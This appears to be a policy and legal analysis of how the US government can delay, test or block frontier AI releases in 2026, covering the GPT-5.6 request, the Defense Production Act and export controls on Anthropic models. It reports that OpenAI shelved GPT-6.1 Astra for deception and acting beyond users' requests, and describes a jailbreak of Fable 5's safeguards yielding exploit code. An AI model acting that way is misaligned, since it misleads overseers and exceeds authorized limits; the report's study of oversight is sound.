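In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

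OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a limited preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' source had described the partners as "government-approved", which suggests more government control than OpenAI's wording does. Altman publicly called the restriction "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

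GPT-5.6 had not failed any publicly known test. OpenAI said the model stayed below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Axios' source said the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials therefore seem to have reacted to how powerful the model was, without claiming that its safeguards had failed.

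OpenAI had several reasons to agree. The Information reported that Altman told staff agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. The company also wanted a say in the permanent process the administration was designing under Executive Order 14409. Ball and Frazier had already pointed out that a developer would not want headlines about cyberattacks by a model that had skipped federal testing, and that cooperation might prevent a mandatory system.

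Fear of government action probably played a part too. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had taken both offline. But fear cannot be the whole explanation. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said a week before that order that it would take part in the voluntary reviews. Axios' source also said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the GPT-5.6 release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Still, from June 12 onwards, every developer knew that a refusal might lead to similar restrictions.

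### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest example of a company stopping a release after bad test results involved no reported government request. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorized limits and one on truthfully reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

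OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away, so a developer's own standards can have an effect. The problem was misaligned behavior, which the federal process might have missed because it focuses on hacking. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and judged the results itself. It also had an older model on sale and released a newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost less by shelving GPT-6.1 than a smaller developer with one product would.

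In the same week, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a safety pact that President Trump announced in September. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, bring in independent auditors and have a board committee review progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

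The audits could at least let someone outside the company notice a bad result. In November, Desai (2026) argued in *Schellman CEO* that the pact had a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she knows the business and would also gain from stricter rules about who may conduct them.

### The unpublished framework

The White House has finished its voluntary framework but has not published it. In August 2026 it would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from journalists.

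In July, officials and companies were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and who could have access to new models, according to *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026), which relied on the *Financial Times*. The final voluntary tests cover the hacking capabilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). After a White House meeting with technology companies on August 4, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts cheaper "open" models, whose files developers publish for anyone to download.

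The exemption has some justification, since cheaper models tend to be less capable and small developers can't easily spare staff for a government review. But nobody can recall a model's files once they are published, whereas a developer that sells access over the internet can switch its model off if something goes wrong. If a cheap open model turned out to be dangerous, a request could therefore have worked only before its release.

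According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the big companies have read the framework but most open-source developers have not. Groups on the left and the right have asked the White House to publish it. In October, Conner listed other things outsiders could not establish, including whether the framework stops a developer from sharing its models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute that now publishes the best evidence about American models could lose access to them.

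Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and an attacker could learn from them which skills matter. Tech Policy Press published a sensible compromise in which officials would keep the detailed benchmarks classified but release rough criteria, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether the review applied to them.

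### Is this already a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice, although no law sets up a licensing system. He accepts that no single step created one, but says three steps together did. In his account, the administration used export controls on one company, its main rival then agreed to a limited launch, and that rival waited for a "green light" before selling to everyone. In his view, officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

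People with very different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The libertarian Cato Institute called the process "a licensing system in disguise".

A license, strictly speaking, is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. OpenAI needed no such permission to launch GPT-5.6 on June 26, and it described the limits as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Conner's case also rests largely on one request and one order. But he is right that the system looks like licensing to a company deciding whether to refuse a request. If refusing might lead to an order that takes its product offline, the company will treat the government's approval as necessary whether or not a statute requires it.

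The main advantage of informal requests is speed. Officials can make a request in an afternoon, while a legislative rule would normally take months. They can also show a company's engineers attack code or classified findings that they could never publish, and the engineers know the model well enough to suggest a fix that officials would not have thought of. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) emphasizes the value of a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. With such a benchmark, officials could base their requests on a measurement and treat companies alike.

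But outsiders can't check whether they do. The Cato Institute complained that nobody knew what had made the Anthropic and OpenAI models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. It dislikes the way the FDA approves drugs, but noted that the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and allow appeals. It concluded that the informal AI process was "somehow worse than a formal licensing process".

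Secrecy also makes favoritism easy. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly treats one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and shuts out the other. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout, the center's director of innovation policy, praised the order for keeping reviews voluntary but warned that they could still turn into a gatekeeping system that favors established companies.

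The critics want different things from Congress. Conner would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and review by a judge. Cato wants a system that covers only significant risks, with firm limits on the regulator. Both would replace the current arrangement with a public law, so officials would lose some of the speed and secrecy that make requests attractive.

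### What the government can do without the company's consent

If a developer refuses every request, officials can still try to protect the people the model might harm. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, can warn hospitals, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure about a new kind of attack. A warning doesn't require the developer to do anything, so officials don't need legal power over the model's release to issue one. They must be careful what they disclose, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential information without legal authority, and the testing agreement may restrict disclosure further. Ball and Frazier add that developers will stop sharing their models if CISA is careless with what it learns.

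Money for defenses is harder to get. Ball and Frazier propose using the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which can pay for public bodies and private companies to receive help such as finding weak points in a network, analyzing malicious software and hunting for intruders. To open the fund, the government must find that a "specific significant incident" has occurred or "is likely to occur imminently". The Homeland Security Act defines a significant incident as one likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to certain national interests, including national security, the economy, and public health and safety.

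Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with advanced hacking skills would probably qualify. They are surely right about the scale of the harm, since the definition is broad and covers a group of related incidents. The words "specific" and "imminently" are harder to satisfy. Selling a model is not itself a cyber incident, and officials may not know before the launch who will attack what, or when. Their argument would be much stronger if the testers had found that the model could break into a particular product that many hospitals use.

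The act gives this decision to the homeland security secretary, although Ball and Frazier give it to CISA's director. The secretary must consult the national cyber director and find that other available resources are probably not enough. Congress provided only $100 million for the fund over five years in the 2021 infrastructure law. That amount would pay for help to some badly exposed organizations but could not secure every network that a new model might threaten.

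### When a request becomes unlawful coercion

The government may try to persuade a company, even bluntly. But the First Amendment forbids it from using threats to suppress speech, whether or not officials issue a formal order.

The Supreme Court established in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) that an official request to stop distributing speech can violate the First Amendment if it carries an implied threat. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles that it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but its notices thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The state argued that it had only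 given advice, but the Court ruled 8–1 for the publishers because people do not lightly ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a regulator with enforcement power. Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, had found that the insurer Lloyd's was breaking state insurance law. According to the NRA's complaint, she told Lloyd's executives that she would be less interested in those violations if the company stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Vullo could criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use the threat of enforcement to punish the NRA for its views.

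Courts look at what officials said and how they said it, whether the officials had regulatory power over the company, whether the company took their words as a threat, and whether they mentioned bad consequences for refusing. No single factor decides the case. Lutnick's involvement in the GPT-5.6 episode would interest a judge because his department had just used export controls against a rival of OpenAI. But nobody has reported that he threatened OpenAI, and the company publicly called the arrangement voluntary.

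An AI developer would also have difficulty using these precedents, because both protect speech and courts have not settled how far releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think that restricting an open release, or customers' online access to a model, would be a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it occurs. If a court disagreed, the developer would need another argument, such as that officials had threatened to use a power they did not have.

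#### Why these cases rarely reach a judge

A company that agrees to a request would usually rather keep the government's goodwill than sue. Even a company willing to sue may have little to challenge. The APA generally allows review only of final agency action, which must have legal consequences, and a phone call asking for two more weeks has none. If the call comes from the White House, the company must also show that an "agency" made the request. The APA does not cover the president, and courts generally hold that it does not cover aides who only advise him either.

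Customers who lose access could sue instead, as the publishers did in *Bantam Books*, but they would have to prove the government caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users and two states accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected the case 6–3 because the plaintiffs had not sufficiently linked the officials' pressure to the harm they expected, and the platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts. OpenAI's customers would have the same problem, since OpenAI could say it chose on its own to start with a small preview.

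A two-week delay will also normally end before a judge can rule on it, and winning damages later is difficult. In 2025, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Vullo*, a federal appeals court held that the official sued in that case was immune from damages because earlier cases had not made it clear enough that her alleged conduct was unlawful.

### The request in the ten-day case

The developer has already refused to delay its release, so officials should ask for a smaller concession. The developer could release the model only to customers whose identities it has checked, or switch off the most dangerous cyber functions and release it to everyone. Either way, it would keep its launch date and some of its revenue.

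Officials could also use the ten days to test the engineers' three objections. The engineers say the bypass required experts, so testers could ask people with ordinary skills to attempt it. Testers could also try to get similar code from models already on sale, to see whether the new model adds any danger. To check the account monitoring, they could repeat the attack from normal customer accounts, with the consent of the company's management but without warning the monitoring team. Everyone involved could review the results privately, without publishing the code. If the engineers were right, officials could drop the request. If they were wrong, the company's managers would find it much harder to justify the launch to their board.

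Meanwhile, CISA could privately alert the makers of any software exploited by the attack code so they could fix it, and warn infrastructure operators to install the fixes. The homeland security secretary would have a much weaker case for opening the response fund unless the testers could connect the code to a particular attack likely to happen soon.

In their last conversation with the developer, officials could say that they considered the release dangerous and would warn infrastructure operators about it. They could probably also say that they were studying whether export law covered the model, if they really were and the danger was the reason. An offer to drop an unrelated investigation in return for a delay would look much more like *Vullo*. If the developer still refused, officials would need a statute that let them give an order.

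## Defense production, emergency and secrecy laws

Congress has passed several broad laws for wars, foreign threats and nuclear secrets, and some are worded loosely enough that officials could try to apply them to an AI model. They might use such a law to make a developer hand over its test results or submit the model for more testing, or to block the model's release. A law that supports one of these actions may not support the others.

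### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. The original act included a power to requisition property, which might have let a president take control of an AI model. Congress let that power and three other parts of the act expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Titles I, III and VII remain.

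Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to work for the national defense. He can move a government order ahead of a company's other work, make a company accept a contract it is able to perform, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary. The government regularly uses the priority power, including for software. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government has barely used the allocation power except to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

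Title III offers companies loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production needed for national defense. In October 2026 the administration used it to put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Presidents of both parties have interpreted "national defense" broadly when awarding this money, a practice Grabow (2026) criticizes in *The Defense Production Act*. An official might try to use Title III to pay for stronger safeguards, but a developer can turn the money down.

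Title VII lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department normally uses this power to study whether American industry can supply the military. Title VII also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies, which give them a defense against antitrust claims. Rival developers could use such an agreement to adopt a common testing period, so that none of them lost customers by waiting, but each company would have to choose to join.

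#### The December 11 deadline

The act is in force on December 5, 2026, but most of it expires on December 11. It lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. Congress moved the date to December 11 in a stopgap spending law, which the president signed on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

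In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The pending bill would restrict the president's use of Title I to dealing with a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. He can now use it whenever he considers it necessary for national defense and can make certain findings about supply. The bill would also generally limit controls on the civilian distribution of a material to one year.

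If the act lapses, the provision on voluntary agreements survives. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists it as one of four permanent sections. The power to demand information is not on that list, although the section that creates it refers to a further two years after the act ends. Officials could argue that this wording lets them keep demanding reports, but a developer could make a good counterargument from the sunset clause.

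### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act in October 2023 to make AI developers report to the government. Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered companies developing powerful models that could pose a serious risk to security. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) advised that the requirement would probably not cover most AI systems.

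Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. These expressly included tests of whether a model could find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Section 4.2 is mostly about reporting test results, although commentators often describe the order as requiring the tests themselves. It set no pass mark and gave officials no power to block a model's release.

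The government prepared to collect the first reports in early 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but did not finish it before Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in Executive Order 14148. The reporting duty ended without a court deciding whether it was lawful.

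Critics objected that Biden had used a defense supply law to regulate a consumer technology. The free-market Mercatus Center pointed out that the order grew out of wider worries such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses. This is a fair criticism of the order as a whole, but less so of Section 4.2, which focused on security. Ball and Frazier make a narrower objection that is harder to answer. They see Title VII as a collection of provisions for administering the act, with an information power meant for finding weak points in supply chains. In their view, a president can use that power to ask whether the country has enough of something it needs for its defense, but not to check whether a product is safe.

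### Using the act to get results or more tests

The government has a reasonable argument for demanding existing test results. Title VII expressly covers reports and records. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and a model that writes working attack code threatens hospitals and power companies. Federal agencies also buy these models, so their safeguards are partly a matter of the reliability of the government's own suppliers. The developer would answer that the president can demand information only to carry out the act, and that no defense order or supply program depends on its test results.

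The government would probably win that dispute if it tied the demand to a real study of defense suppliers, but a general demand for safety data would be riskier. The 2023 order would help a little because, as Rozenshtein observes, it makes it harder to argue that the act doesn't apply to AI at all. But an earlier president's use of the act in this way doesn't prove that the act allows it.

Compulsory testing would require a much broader reading of Title VII. Officials would have to argue that the power to inspect a company's property lets them run thousands of attacks on its model, or that the power to obtain information lets them make the company create new information. Ball and Frazier conclude that no part of the act clearly covers making a developer disclose the model itself.

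Under Title I, the government could also place a priority order for access to the model and then test it. This works well for a model already on sale. If the model is unreleased, the developer could invoke a Commerce Department regulation that lets companies reject priority orders for products they don't supply or services they don't perform. The department can direct otherwise, but it would then have to defend an exception to its own rule, and the developer would argue that Congress never clearly allowed the government to order new products. Testers also often need a version with its safeguards removed, which is even less like anything the developer sells.

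#### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon came close to testing the limits of Title I in February 2026. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to override those terms unless the company dropped them by February 27.

Rozenshtein distinguishes two things Hegseth might have meant. If the Pentagon wanted the same model on different terms, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product, and the broad wording of the allocation power arguably supported it. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions, that was much more like ordering a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but a court might still refuse to read a supply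 law as letting the government make a company redesign its product.

The administration had apparently dropped the threat by the Friday deadline, according to Lawfare, and moved to exclude Anthropic as a supplier instead. Two Democratic senators had objected before then, including Elizabeth Warren, who said Congress had not passed the act to let officials "extort American companies", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported. No judge ruled on whether the act allowed such an order. The threat may still have been useful to officials, because a company facing criminal penalties cannot safely ignore an order while waiting to learn whether it is valid.

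### Why a power to compel production is a poor basis for a ban

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply more than it was willing to sell, whereas an official facing a failed test wants a company to sell less. Congress wrote Title I to solve shortages, and an order to make ventilators does that by getting them to hospitals. An order forbidding a company to sell a model supplies nothing, so its only benefit is the harm it prevents. A court would look for some sign that Congress had that kind of benefit in mind.

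The best argument for a ban relies on allocation. To let hospitals, utilities and software companies find and fix their own weaknesses, the government could assign them the model's entire output for 30 days, leaving none for the public. Formally, this would direct a service to people who need it for the national defense. It would also resemble the early access that Executive Order 14409 encourages.

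But Title I restricts the use of this power in civilian markets. The president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the normal civilian supply. An AI model is rarely scarce, because a developer can usually serve defenders and ordinary customers at the same time. The officials' complaint is that too many people would have the model. A severe shortage of computing capacity might justify reserving some for defenders, but the same reason would apply to a model that had passed every test.

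Government lawyers could reply that an online model is a service, and that the restriction covers only materials. The wording gives them some support, but this reading would mean, oddly, that Congress put careful limits on rationing copper and almost none on rationing services. Given the major questions doctrine, a court would be unlikely to conclude that this gap lets the government license the AI industry.

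### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The wording of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law at issue in the tariff case, is more promising. It lets the president "prevent or prohibit" a wide range of transactions once he has declared an emergency. The tariff ruling does not stop him from banning the dealings the act lists.

The act lets officials use these powers only against an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and only on transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Officials could meet the threat requirement by pointing to foreign hackers. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and later presidents have built on it. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, relied on that emergency when it told the Commerce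 Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

The property requirement is harder to meet. A contract to sell access normally gives a foreigner an interest only if the customer is abroad, for example in Germany. The government could argue that foreign investors own part of the developer, or that foreign attackers will use American accounts, but that reasoning would extend the act to much of the domestic economy.

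Mark and Scher think the act may allow restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency, while Ball and Frazier reject it as a basis for a domestic review system. These views can be reconciled, because a president has a real argument for cutting off foreign buyers but a weak one for making an American company get approval before it sells to Americans.

The act has an exception for "information or informational materials", even when the buyer is foreign. Congress wanted books, films and news to cross borders during a sanctions dispute, and later made clear that the format doesn't matter. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress eventually passed a separate law to force TikTok's sale.

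A developer would argue that a model's answers count as information because they are text and computer code. The government would answer that an attack tool is different from a film, and that people buy access to a model for what it can do. The TikTok rulings favor the developer, but they concerned videos that people shared with each other. Courts have not decided whether the exception for information covers a system that writes a new program for each customer. The government's argument is stronger when it can show that the program breaks into hospital computer systems.

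### Technology from foreign adversaries

The Commerce Department's power over a Chinese model is much clearer. In 2019 President Trump used the emergency powers act to order controls on information technology from "foreign adversaries". The department's regulations now let it review transactions involving technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of countries such as China and Russia. If it finds an unacceptable risk to national security, it can prohibit the transaction or allow it with conditions.

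In June 2024 the department used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. It based the ban on the access antivirus software has to a computer and on the Russian government's power over the company. It did not have to show that Kaspersky had attacked an American customer.

A test result could support a similar finding about a Chinese model, especially if the model inserted hidden flaws into code or sent users' data abroad. The department could demand information from the companies involved and make outside testing a condition of doing business. A ban would work best against access that a Chinese company sold directly. The department could try to stop American cloud companies from hosting an open model, but it could not recall files people had already downloaded. Because the rules rest on the emergency powers act, the exception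 for informational materials would be at issue again.

The government could not use these rules against an American model with no significant foreign component. If an American developer built its product on a Chinese open model, officials could try to treat the Chinese model as foreign technology. They would need to show that the Chinese connection caused a risk, because a jailbreak that works equally well on a purely American model has little to do with a foreign adversary.

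### Closing communications facilities in wartime

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities or put them under government control, with compensation for the owners, if he proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added this power in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

An aggressive lawyer would argue that a data center answering questions over cables is a facility for wire communication. On that reading, the president could shut down the servers that run a model without deciding whether the model was lawful. The developer would reply that Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph networks, and that a company that delivers a product over a network does not operate that network.

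Section 706 would be a poor tool even if the government won that argument. The president would have to proclaim a war or the threat of one, a drastic response to a dispute over a jailbreak. Closing a data center would also cut off older models and unrelated customers, and the developer could move the new model elsewhere until officials found and closed that site too. The section doesn't address test results or give testers access.

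### When a model reveals nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to attaching a legal consequence to a model's output. It controls "restricted data", which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Information in these categories is restricted from the moment someone creates it until the government declassifies it, even if its creator has never worked for the government and no official has marked it secret.

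Suppose Energy Department scientists test a model and it produces a workable design for part of a nuclear weapon. They compare the design with classified ones and conclude that it contains restricted data. A person who discloses such data commits a crime if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country. A warning from the department would make it hard for the developer to claim it had no such reason. The attorney general could also ask a court to block the disclosure, as the government did against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979.

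In a 2024 national security memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, President Biden told the Energy Department to develop ways to test whether AI models add to nuclear risks. These tests need government scientists because a company's staff generally cannot see the classified material needed to check a model's answers.

The power is still very narrow. Much of nuclear physics is public or declassified, so a model that explains how fission works reveals no secret. Code for cyberattacks and instructions for making a biological weapon fall outside the act, however dangerous they are. A court order would also cover only the restricted data, so a developer that reliably blocked answers containing it could probably still sell the product. Publishing the model's files would be different, since users can remove safeguards from a copy they control.

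Courts have not had to decide whether a model "discloses" a design that it would produce only if asked the right question. If the model worked out the design from public sources, the developer might argue that it never had a secret to disclose. The act's definition does not depend on where the data came from, which favors the government. But applying that definition to reasoning that nobody has yet asked a model to perform would be new.

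Mark and Scher suggest the act as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research. Congress could pass a comparable law for AI, though it would raise free speech problems. The existing act does not make a method of training models secret merely because it is powerful.

### The statutes in the ten-day case

The table shows what the government could do under each law after a failed test. The entries for the Defense Production Act assume that it remains in force.

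| Law | Hand over test results | Submit to more testing | Stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | No clear power | By buying access, most safely once the model is on sale | Very doubtful |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Can pay for cooperation | Can pay for cooperation | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Plausible, if tied to a defense supply study | Doubtful | No |
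| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | For covered foreign transactions | No clear power | At most for foreign customers, subject to the information exception |
| Foreign-adversary technology rules | Yes, for a covered Chinese model | As a condition of doing business | Yes, but with limits for open models |
| Communications Act, section 706 | No | No | Only in war or under threat of war, by closing facilities |
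| Atomic Energy Act | For results that bear on nuclear secrets | No clear power | Only where release would disclose restricted data |

The developer in the ten-day case is American and the testers found attack code, so neither the foreign-adversary rules nor the Atomic Energy Act applies. The most useful step would be a Title VII demand for the company's records, because officials know what their testers found but lack the evidence behind the engineers' objections.

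The Commerce Department could ask for the developer's red-team results and monitoring tests as part of a study of software suppliers to the military and critical infrastructure. It should ask for a few specific documents rather than send a long questionnaire, which the company could reasonably say it needed weeks to answer. The Defense Production Act restricts publication of confidential business information, so officials could use the answers to decide what to do next but could not freely publish them.

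The government would have to move quickly. If the ten days began on December 5, 2026, the launch would fall on December 15, four days after the act is due to expire. Unless Congress had renewed the act by then, a demand sent on the first day would have a stronger legal basis than one sent on the eighth. The developer could also comply in full and still launch on schedule, since a duty to hand over records doesn't require it to wait for the government to read them.

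The president could try to block foreign sales under the emergency powers act at the same time. The company would probably sue over the exception for informational materials. Even if the government won, the model would still go on sale to Americans, and a foreign attacker would need only an American account or an American willing to share one.

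## Export controls and the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. It sent the company a single letter, and within hours nobody in the United States or abroad could use the models. No official is known to have used the defense production, emergency or secrecy laws to take a model off the market.

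### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

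After the release, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, made the finding that led to the order. They got past Fable's safeguards. The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He wrote that the company needed a license to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

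Company staff and officials then met almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal grounds and evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the ban. In a second letter, first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the ban.

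Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

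Spencer Fane notes that nobody has published the exact terms of those commitments, and that the withdrawal letter set no criteria for a new ban and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Four weeks earlier, Executive Order 14409 had described government testing as voluntary, but Anthropic promised officials more access to its models while its two best products were off the market.

### What officials and Anthropic say went wrong

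Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, he said, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

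Anthropic called the flaw minor. On June 12 it said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and the demonstration it had seen revealed a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested whether other models could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

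Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had an interest in the result, but officials have not publicly responded to them. The comparisons matter more than anything else in the dispute, because withdrawing a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the government's own tester, had tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that prompted the ban, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

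Officials can point out that Anthropic trained a new filter within about two weeks, and that it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, but the speed of the fix suggests that asking for one was reasonable.

The two accounts are partly about different things. Anthropic could have been right about the flaw and still have dismissed officials' concerns. To judge whether it did, an outsider would need to know when officials first raised the problem, what they showed the company and how long they gave it. The House members asked about all three.

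Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, gave little more detail in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He would not confirm a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

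Some observers suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But officials also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that same month.

### How export licensing works

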